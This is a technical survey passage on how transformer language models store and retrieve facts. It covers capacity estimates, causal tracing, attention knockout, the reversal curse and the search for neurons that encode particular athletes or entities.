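In the constructions above, the vector for a person only identifies that person, and the facts are stored in the weights that process it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the vector for each subject already contains the answers and a small MLP selects the one that fits the question.

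Suppose a model has to store each person's birthplace, occupation and native language. In the simplest version, the person's embedding has three blocks, which hold the vectors for, say, "London", "physicist" and "English". The word "occupation" in the question switches off the neurons that read the other two blocks, so the MLP passes on only the vector for "physicist". The MLP's weights need to encode which block holds occupations, but not facts about any particular person.

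Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, this arrangement needs embeddings with only about $R \log N$ dimensions and an MLP about as wide. The total parameter count is not much smaller than in the key-value account, because the facts now take up space in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject.

To see whether training finds this solution, they trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, it memorised every fact using 128 dimensions when the embeddings were trained, but needed 512 when they were frozen at random values.

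They then froze a trained model, made up a new set of facts, and replaced the old embeddings with ones calculated to encode the new facts in the same format. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, so its MLP can't have been a list of the old facts.

The two kinds of storage also failed differently when the models were too small. With learned embeddings, 78–84% of the errors gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, as if the model had answered "London" when asked for an occupation. A model with frozen embeddings made this kind of error 39% of the time it was wrong, compared with 84% for a learned-embedding model with about the same overall accuracy. This suggests that the pattern of a model's mistakes could help show how it stores facts, but Ravfogel and colleagues haven't tested this in large language models.

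Their evidence from such models comes from linear probes, which they trained on the activations at the last token of a subject's name in five language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The probes could often identify the subject's attributes. They worked best about 50–80% of the way through the layers and much less well on the input embeddings. This would be expected if most names consist of several tokens, since "Michael Jordan" then has no row of its own in the embedding table. Earlier layers have to build the vector that contains his attributes, and they could do so by looking up keys and values, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the same recall. The probes also don't show that the model uses the attributes they identify.

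The geometric account also suggests why chaining facts in a single pass takes a lot of capacity. To answer a question with $k$ steps, the model can look up one answer per layer, which in this construction requires a large lookup table in each of $k$ layers. Or the subject's embedding can hold the answers to every possible chain, which takes about $R^k \log N$ dimensions. With 10 relations, there are 1,000 three-step chains for each subject. A model that writes down each intermediate answer avoids both requirements, because it can fetch a new embedding at every step.

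### Measuring how much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts trained models hold. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose these at random, except for the place of work, which the employer determined. Each biography contained 47.6 bits of information, counting the choice of pronoun but not the name. They then trained models of different sizes from scratch on these biographies alone.

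They measured what a model had learned from the probability it gave to the right answer. If an attribute has $D$ equally likely values and the model gives the right one probability $p$, it has learned

$$\log_2 D + \log_2 p \ \text{ bits}$$

Correctly naming one of 300 universities with certainty counts as 8.2 bits. Giving the right one a probability of one half counts as 7.2 bits, and a uniform guess counts as zero. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for all the people, including those for their names, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

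Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter when training exposed them to each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The facts were also usable, since after further training on questions about half of the people, the models could answer similar questions about most of the others.

At 1,000 exposures, models without MLP layers had about the same capacity as models with them. This supports Nichani and colleagues' conclusion that attention weights can also store facts. At 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

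Other text in the training data can also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much text about people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn. At 100 exposures, the capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token in front of each useful biography, it fell by only a factor of two. Capacity did not fall when the added text instead repeated a few facts many times.

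In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from. Each training example was a sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, so each sequence carried 704 bits. From this, the researchers subtracted the number of bits needed to encode the sequence using the trained model's predictions, and counted the difference as memorised. They made the datasets larger until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising.

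Small GPT-style models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold the information in about 5,100 of these sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for memory.

The two studies get different figures partly because Morris and colleagues count every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although their models also have to learn the surrounding sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell slightly when each biography had a single fixed wording, which they attribute to the model memorising sentence structure. A model trained on biographies may also need some of its weights to connect a name to the right fact in many wordings, whereas a random sequence always continues in the same way.

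Training length may matter too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so each sequence in a dataset of 16,000 appeared about 128,000 times. In the two largest datasets, each sequence appeared only a few hundred times, and one model had reached about 80% and 55% of its capacity on them when training stopped. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 exposures would add much in their setting. They calculated their 2-bit figure from prediction losses and tested quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) separately. Morris and colleagues incorrectly describe the figure as an estimate from quantisation.

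*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two studies into a range of 2–4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the approach of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the task, the training and the method of counting, so we can't use a single value to calculate how many facts a commercial model holds.

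When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn more general patterns. Models trained on the largest datasets could complete unseen passages about as often as passages from their training text, so completing a training passage was no longer evidence that a model had memorised it.

### Why larger models keep rare facts

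A rare fact can be lost even if a model has room for it. Suppose the associative memory described above stores one fact at only 0.3 of normal strength because the fact rarely appeared in training. With 10,000 other facts in 1,000 dimensions, the largest wrong score is about 0.4, higher than the fact's own score of about 0.3, so the memory returns a wrong answer. In 2,000 dimensions, the largest wrong score falls to about 0.2, and the memory usually gets the fact right.

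Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a pattern in large models that fits this picture. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the references were real. The topics ranged from broad ones with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Quality followed an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

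Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 60% of the variation across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 74–94% within single families of models. Smith and colleagues interpret a frequent topic as a stronger signal and a larger model as having less noise, but they acknowledge that the curve could have other explanations. The number of published works is also only a rough guide to what the training text contained.

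A model's size also affects how long it retains what it learns during training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of invented tasks. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches, and only the larger models learned the rarer tasks.

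The researchers traced how this happened in a simpler network. Small networks learned a little from examples of a rare task, but updates for common tasks erased it before the next examples came. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only weak updates, and what the networks learned about the rare task could accumulate. Likewise, in the language models, updates from ordinary text interfered with the invented task at 20 million parameters but hardly at all at 1 billion.

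Huang and colleagues tested tasks that follow a rule, not recall of arbitrary facts. The same process would plausibly help a model retain a birthday that rarely appears in its training data, but their experiments don't show this. They do suggest that memory can help a model learn to compute, since a model that retains its few examples for longer has more chance to find the rule behind them.

### What dense packing means for finding a fact

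In the example with 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, storing one fact changes each of the million weights by about 0.001, while a typical weight is about 0.1. Inspecting any single weight would therefore reveal nothing about the fact. Switching off one of the 1,000 outputs would lower the right answer's score by about 0.001 for every fact, so ablating outputs one at a time would not locate the fact either. An investigator could still remove the fact cleanly by subtracting $v_j k_j^{\top}$, the product of its value and key, but would need to know both first.

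The capacity measurements also make it unlikely that a full model has a separate neuron for each fact. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, a neuron has 2,048 weights. At 2 bits each, they could hold about 4,100 bits, but identifying one of 300 universities takes only 8.2 bits. A neuron used for only that fact would leave 99.8% of its capacity unused.

This argument is weaker for models that aren't full. The measurements come from fairly small models that researchers filled with random information. A large model could give a very common fact more space, and perhaps neurons of its own. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge, which is one sign of how tightly facts are packed near the limit. They compare this to a safe with several combination locks, but they left the experiment out of their paper.

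The same experiment shows why removing layers is a poor way to find where a fact is stored. If recall needs several layers to work together, removing any of them can stop the model from recalling a fact, even if most of the information is elsewhere. It is often easier to start from a particular question, because the model then has to bring the answer from its weights into its activations, where an investigator can trace it.

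## Tracing how a stored fact reaches the output

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the city must come from the model's weights and reach the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Researchers use two main methods, causal tracing and attention knockout, to locate where these two steps happen in the model.

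### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It compares three kinds of run on the same prompt. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one activation from the clean run, at one position and one layer. They repeat this for every position and layer to see which restorations bring back the answer.

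Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 60% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted run, and restoring one vector raises it to 35%. The total effect of the noise is 55 percentage points, and restoring the vector recovers 30 of them.

Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 points in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring vectors at the prompt's last position in the final layers also had a large effect, as expected, since the model reads its prediction from there.

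The researchers then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the last token of the subject, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Next, they restored a clean vector but kept the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring those in higher layers still worked. The answer therefore depends on how the middle MLP layers change the subject's vector.

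The vector restored at layer 15 contains everything that the earlier layers added at that position. A peak there shows only that the vector has become useful by that layer, not that layer 15 holds the fact.

### Attention knockout

Causal tracing shows where useful information is, but not when it moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so the researchers blocked chosen connections by setting the attention from one position to another to zero. If blocking the connection from the last position to "Space Needle" in certain layers makes "Seattle" much less likely, the prediction depended on information moving from the subject to the last position in those layers.

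The experiment covered about 1,200 facts in GPT-2 XL and a similar number in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last position in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from the other words, which state the relation ("is in downtown"), cut the probability by 35–45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before it receives the critical information about the subject.

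Information can get around a block if it has already moved in an earlier layer. To limit this, Geva and colleagues blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, which makes the timing less precise.

### Assembling, enriching and extracting

These experiments and later ones suggest that factual recall has three stages. The model first combines the tokens of the subject's name at the name's last token. MLP layers then add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at that token. Finally, attention heads at the end of the prompt extract the requested attribute.

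Google DeepMind's team found good evidence for the first stage in its study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. The first two layers bring the parts of an athlete's name together at its last token. When the team replaced the output of every later attention layer with its average, the model could still look up the athlete's sport almost as well. The words before the name made little difference either. When a prompt gives the subject before the relation, as the Space Needle prompt does, the computation at the subject's last token can't use the relation to determine which attribute is needed.

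To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to the vector at the subject's last token and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then calculated the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, it was only 4.1% for the average of the name's original embeddings. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

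This measure counts associated words as well as true attributes. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

For the last stage, the researchers examined what each attention layer added at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of the queries, the model's answer was the top-scoring token in the output of at least one attention layer. This fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads did more than copy the most prominent attribute.

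In a simpler example from the Pythia study, the DeepMind team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the last token of the athlete's name with a linear classifier. They built it from the weights of one attention head and the output vectors for the three sports, and it identified the sport with 98% accuracy. Applied at layer 6, the same classifier was about 90% accurate, so the lookup was mostly complete long before that head used the result.

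The attention layers that extract an answer may also store facts themselves. Geva and colleagues found that in about 30% of the cases where an attention layer produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, the weights of an attention head already linked part of the subject's name to that answer. This fits the finding by Nichani and colleagues that attention weights can store facts.

### Do other models work the same way?

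Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each (*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, 2025). Most GPT and Llama models followed the pattern Meng and colleagues found, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had an unusually large effect.

Their other tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, holding the most important attention layers at their corrupted values reduced the restoration effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for MLP layers. But when the researchers set the early attention outputs to zero, the subject's vector lost many of its attributes. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention layers. The loss could also occur if these layers mainly assemble the subject's name, because the lookup would fail without the assembled name,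 wherever the facts are stored.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports a more conventional picture of Qwen. It traced four models, some of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the main early effect came from MLP layers at the subject's last token, and in Qwen early attention made only a secondary contribution. The route seems fairly general, but how much attention and MLP layers each contribute depends partly on the model and the test.

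### Several contributions to one answer

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found a less tidy mechanism than the three stages might suggest, in which one head would extract the right attribute and ignore the rest. The study used 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, and split each head's contribution to the answer's score by the tokens it came from.

On the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend mainly to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". These subject heads can also promote irrelevant attributes, and one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads attend mainly to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last position also promote many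 countries. "Italy" scores highest because it fits both the subject and the relation. "Albania" comes second because it is a country, and "Rome" comes third because it is connected with the Colosseum.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that recognises multiples of 6. One part adds 1 if a number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither part tests for divisibility by 6.

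An additive mechanism can mislead anyone looking for a single cause. Here are some invented scores for the Colosseum prompt, leaving out the mixed heads:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

"Italy" has the highest total, but none of the three contributions would select it on its own. Removing the subject heads changes the answer to "Spain", and removing the relation heads changes it to "Rome". An investigator who tried only one of these ablations might conclude that the fact was stored in whichever heads they removed. Removing the MLP layers leaves "Italy" in first place, so those layers would appear to do nothing.

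The heads' measured contributions also depend on which answer "Italy" is compared with. If the investigator measures only its lead over "Spain", the subject heads contribute +2 and the relation heads −0.5, so the relation heads seem harmful. If the investigator measures its lead over "Rome", the subject heads contribute −1.5 and the relation heads +2. Activation patching between two questions about countries would miss the relation heads, because their output is much the same for both.

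Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each mechanism matters overall, and they acknowledge that their boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary. But *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that contributions from two routes add up in four other open-weight models. It examined facts that depend on a date, such as who led a country in a given year. The date changes the subject's vector, and the model also reads the date directly at the last position. Most queries use both routes.

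### Reading an attribute with a linear formula

If enrichment has already put an attribute into the subject's vector, extracting it might take only a simple calculation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. For each relation, they approximated everything the model does after a middle layer with one formula:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

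Here $s$ is the vector at the subject's last token and $o$ is the final vector at the last position. The matrix $W$ describes how small changes in $s$ affect $o$, averaged over eight example subjects, and $b$ is a constant vector calculated from the same examples. The number $\beta$ corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the changes.

The researchers tested 47 relations in GPT-J, including facts, common sense and grammar. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. For some other relations, it failed almost completely. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

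They also inverted the formula to calculate how to change Miles Davis's vector so that the model would say he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. For almost all relations, such edits worked at least as often as the formula correctly predicted the model's answer. This is evidence that the model uses the information the formula extracts from the vector.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) investigated why the formula works much better for some relations than for others. In OLMo-3-7B, it matched the model 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. They built a separate reading of each subject's vector from the neutral prompt "... is known for", without using the relation, and recorded how highly this reading ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, the ranking had a correlation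 of 0.74 with how well the formula worked.

A linear formula seems to work best when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. A formula can also score well because many answers start with the same token. When asked where 91 people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, and a formula can match that token without identifying any university.

### Facts that don't come out

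A model can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the right one. Hernandez and colleagues showed this by stating a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then asking GPT-J to complete the sentence a third time. On nearly 12,000 such prompts, the model's top answer was true 2% of the time. When they applied their formula to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the formula's top answer was true 54% of the time.

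Other failures depend on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe one in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. For facts trained with the description first, as in this example, the largest model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction. In reverse it was zero, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

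Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Privacy training may have lowered the second figure, though Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

The three-stage account helps explain this. Enrichment at "Tom Cruise" can make his mother's name available, but nothing in that process adds "Tom Cruise" to the vector for Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The linear associative memory described earlier has the same asymmetry. Multiplying its entry $v k^{\top}$ by the key $k$ returns the value $v$, but multiplying it by $v$ returns $v$ scaled by the overlap between $k$ and $v$, which is close to zero for unrelated vectors. A reverse lookup needs a second entry, $k v^{\top}$. *Breaking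 the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, training on one direction leaves the weights for the other at zero.

Some training methods hide words in sentences and teach the model to restore them, which can enable it to answer reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only when training makes the model predict the entity the reversed question asks for. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores a separate entry for each direction. A trace of one question is therefore weak evidence about how the model would answer its reverse.

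Models can also recognise a fact that they can't produce, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied it in *The Future of Facts* by teaching 150 invented facts to eight models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. To test generation, they asked questions such as what cures an invented disease. To test verification, they asked whether a named drug was the cure. The models learned to verify answers before they could generate them. When training continued on unrelated facts, generation collapsed while verification declined more slowly. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap on real data such as old basketball scores.

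Some gap is expected, because recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. In the earlier example of a memory with 10,000 facts, a weakly stored fact scored 0.3 and lost to the highest-scoring wrong answer, at about 0.4. But the typical wrong answer scored within about 0.1 of zero, so the fact would still usually outscore a wrong answer chosen at random.

In *Inside-Out* (2025), a model failed to produce the right answer to some questions in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers added the right answer to the list of answers it had produced, the model ranked it above all the wrong ones. A weak signal doesn't so easily explain this result. In such cases the fact appears to be stored but hard to reach.

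*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between facts that a model hasn't stored, facts it has stored but can't recall, and facts it recalls only after writing out some reasoning. Such reasoning may help even if it contains no logical steps. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) took related facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning and put them in the prompt. These facts helped the model recall the answer even with its reasoning switched off.

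Most tracing studies leave out these failures because they select questions that the model answers correctly. So they describe successful recall but provide much less evidence about where recall fails.

### The lookup itself

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer recalls properties of the subject and adds them to the subject's vector. They conjectured that any of these layers could store any given fact. Later experiments make it harder to assign a fact to one layer.

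Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced 2,000 facts in each of two models. On the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the vectors for her name at one layer by copying them into all later layers. If the model still answered "German", those vectors needed no further processing. On average, the vectors could be frozen from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

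They then looked for layers the model could skip when processing the name. They replaced the activations in those layers with those for another person, such as Bill Gates, to make sure that the layers carried no useful information about the original person. Most facts still needed several layers, but these weren't always consecutive. At least one layer was unnecessary in 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen.

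For about 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the network, that could do the job. They don't know whether models use these alternative routes in normal operation or only when an experiment forces them to.

These methods also don't explain how the layers produce the answer. In the Pythia study, a simple classifier could barely read an athlete's sport from the vector entering layer 2. By the end of layer 6, the DeepMind team could read it with 85% accuracy, using only the name and the five MLP layers in between. Tracing had narrowed the lookup to those five layers, but it didn't show which neurons recognise a particular name or how their outputs combine to give the right sport.

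## Reading stored facts from individual neurons

Once tracing has narrowed a lookup to a few MLP layers, an investigator can examine what each neuron in those layers contributes. Researchers disagree about how much this can reveal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried it in 2023, studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, and judged that the attempt had mostly failed. In 2026, other researchers reported that the neurons of newer models are far easier to read than most of the field had assumed.

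### The athlete lookup

The *Fact Finding* series of posts cuts the model down to the part that tells baseball, basketball and American football apart. For an athlete with a two-token name, this part starts from the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The sum passes through the MLPs of layers 2 to 6, which contain about 50,000 neurons, and a linear readout then gives the sport.

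A network can't solve this task by adding up separate clues from the two names. Suppose a basketball score gives Michael 1 point, Jordan 3, Tim 2 and Duncan 2, and any total of at least 4 counts as basketball. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both pass with 4 points, but the made-up player Tim Jordan also passes, with 5. Any points that let both real players pass will also let through at least one made-up player, because the totals for Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan add up to the same number as the totals for the real players. The network has to respond to the combination of names, which requires neurons with a non-linear response.

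### Detecting a name in one step

A single neuron, like the toy Michael Jordan neuron described earlier, can respond to a combination. The team first hypothesized that many neurons do this in parallel, each for some group of athletes, and that each adds everything the model has stored about the athlete.

If every neuron works directly from the name, the five layers don't need one another's results. The team tested this by replacing what one layer passes to another with its average over many athletes, while leaving the layer's contribution to the final readout intact. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut the paths out of layer 2. This doesn't rule out the idea that neurons work directly from the name, because layer 2 may change every name in the same way and later layers may have adapted to the change.

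The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan and replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and a year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

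For the last test, the team measured how strongly a neuron responds to the combination of two names, beyond its response to each name separately:

$$\text{excess} = E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other surname}) - E(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + E(\text{neither})$$

Here $E$ is the neuron's average activation. A neuron that fires at strength 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise has an excess of 1. One that adds 1 for each name has an excess of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For neurons that directly feed the attention head that extracts the sport, the team calculated how much of each neuron's excess came from its own activation function. The median was about 23%, so most of the combining had happened in earlier layers. The team was wary of relying on such an intricate measurement, but all three results were evidence against one-step detection.

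### Scrambling the name first

The second hypothesis is that early layers hash names. A hash function turns each input into an output that looks random, so similar inputs no longer have similar outputs. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith would get nearly unrelated vectors, and later layers could then match each vector to a sport without the Tim Jordan problem.

Two results don't fit a pure hash function. A probe for the athlete's sport became more accurate fairly smoothly through the layers, though with a clear jump between layers 4 and 5. A pure hash function needs no information about athletes, so the sport should be unreadable until the lookup begins. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for new combinations of the same first names and surnames, whereas a hash function should process real and made-up names the same way.

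The prediction that the layers do more than add up clues held up better. If a layer only adds up clues, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan should add up to the same total as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLP layers went 60–70% of the way to breaking this equality completely. The team thought the lookup might work partly by scrambling, with some information about the sport appearing early, but found this weaker hypothesis extremely hard to falsify.

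The search did find one readable neuron, in layer 5. It fires more strongly on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. In part, the neuron amplifies signs of baseball that earlier layers have written.

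On Wikipedia text, the same neuron also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". One reader of the post suggested that the second case isn't so odd, because the neuron also lowers the score for American football, a game without goals, and so may respond to evidence against that sport. Whether a neuron's activations look unrelated depends partly on how hard someone looks for a connection.

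The team raised a third possibility but didn't test it. Each neuron might be a very weak classifier, with the right answer emerging only from the sum. Suppose 10,000 neurons each favour the right one of two sports 51% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote among them would be right about 98% of the time, but studying any one neuron would reveal almost nothing. The dependence between layers counts against a simple vote, but not against a version in which some neurons also build on the output of others. The team found this discouraging, because each time it ruled out a precise hypothesis, a vaguer one remained that was harder to test.

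### Why a lookup might have no explanation

Google DeepMind's team then argued that the task itself caused the difficulty. People explain a network by finding meaningful intermediate states, such as the edges an image classifier detects to recognise many different objects.

The team distinguishes properties that many examples share, such as the first name George, from properties specific to one example, such as being Michael Jordan. In a pure memorisation task, known examples don't help with new ones, so no shared property available before the lookup can indicate the answer. If one could, the model could use it to guess the answers for new examples.

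An intermediate state must therefore represent either something irrelevant or a mixture of individual examples. The team found irrelevant properties in Pythia, where the first name George remained readable through all five layers. A mixture might be three parts Michael Jordan to half a part George Brett, with no more general description. A complete account of the lookup would then have to list every name and its sport.

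The argument is sound for an entirely arbitrary task, but few real tasks are entirely arbitrary. Surnames give some information about an athlete's sport, and a model may also pick up on the cultural origin of a name. Facts about an athlete can also predict each other, even when the name predicts none of them. A player for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball in the NBA and works in Chicago, so a model can save space by storing these facts together. The team accepts that both kinds of regularity allow meaningful intermediate states, and is pessimistic only about what the model still has to memorise.

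Its definition excludes properties that depend on the answer, such as "plays basketball", because the model doesn't have them when the lookup starts. But a network with several layers can look up one fact and use it to find the next. For example, "NBA player" might be the result of a lookup in layer 3 and an input to another lookup in layer 5.

The argument has a second gap. It shows that no general property separates the athletes, but "this is Michael Jordan" is readable without being a general property. A model could first identify the person and then attach every fact about that person to the identification. Because space is limited, a network will probably mix many people in each neuron, but the argument doesn't prove that it must.

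### Neurons for single people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call entity cells, neurons that each identify one person, place or thing. "Grandmothers" refers to an old idea in neuroscience that a brain might have a single cell for recognising your grandmother.

They gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as $z$, its distance from the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts, in standard deviations. Each neuron then received a score:

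$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron with $z$ values of 9 and 11 scores 100. One with values of 2 and 18 has the same mean but scores 12.5, because its response depends on the question in the prompt. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate for that entity.

For 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in the first six layers. Yona and colleagues then multiplied each candidate's activation by a negative number and checked whether the model could still recall facts about the entity. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, the intervention damaged recall of the neuron's own entity without disrupting the model.

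This is a harsher test than switching the neuron off, because it adds the neuron's usual vector with its sign reversed and at three times its strength. It may therefore do more damage than silencing the neuron would.

The opposite experiment is more persuasive. The researchers replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average vector for all entities, and activated the Obama neuron. Of 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, 69 now had the right answer among the model's top five predictions. Activating another entity's neuron worked for only 2. Using up to five neurons instead of one hardly helped. The researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity, from a range that reached 200 times the normal deviation from average, and they acknowledge that this makes the result look better.

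The same neuron usually ranked first when the researchers misspelled Obama's name, and the neuron for Paris also responded to the city's name in other languages. But in the full list of neurons, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name, so some of these neurons may respond to a final word and its associations rather than to one entity.

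Of the other six models, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had nearly the same neurons. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was weaker. In OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA, the researchers could often find candidates in early layers, but changing them had much less consistent effects. This may partly explain why the Pythia study found no neurons that mattered for all nine facts about Michael Jordan. That study also used a gentler intervention, replacing activations with averages.

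Entity cells can't account for every entity a model can recall facts about. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, and Wikipedia alone has articles on millions of subjects. One neuron might represent Barack Obama, while combinations of neurons represent minor politicians. The study covered only popular entities, which are the most likely to have a dedicated neuron.
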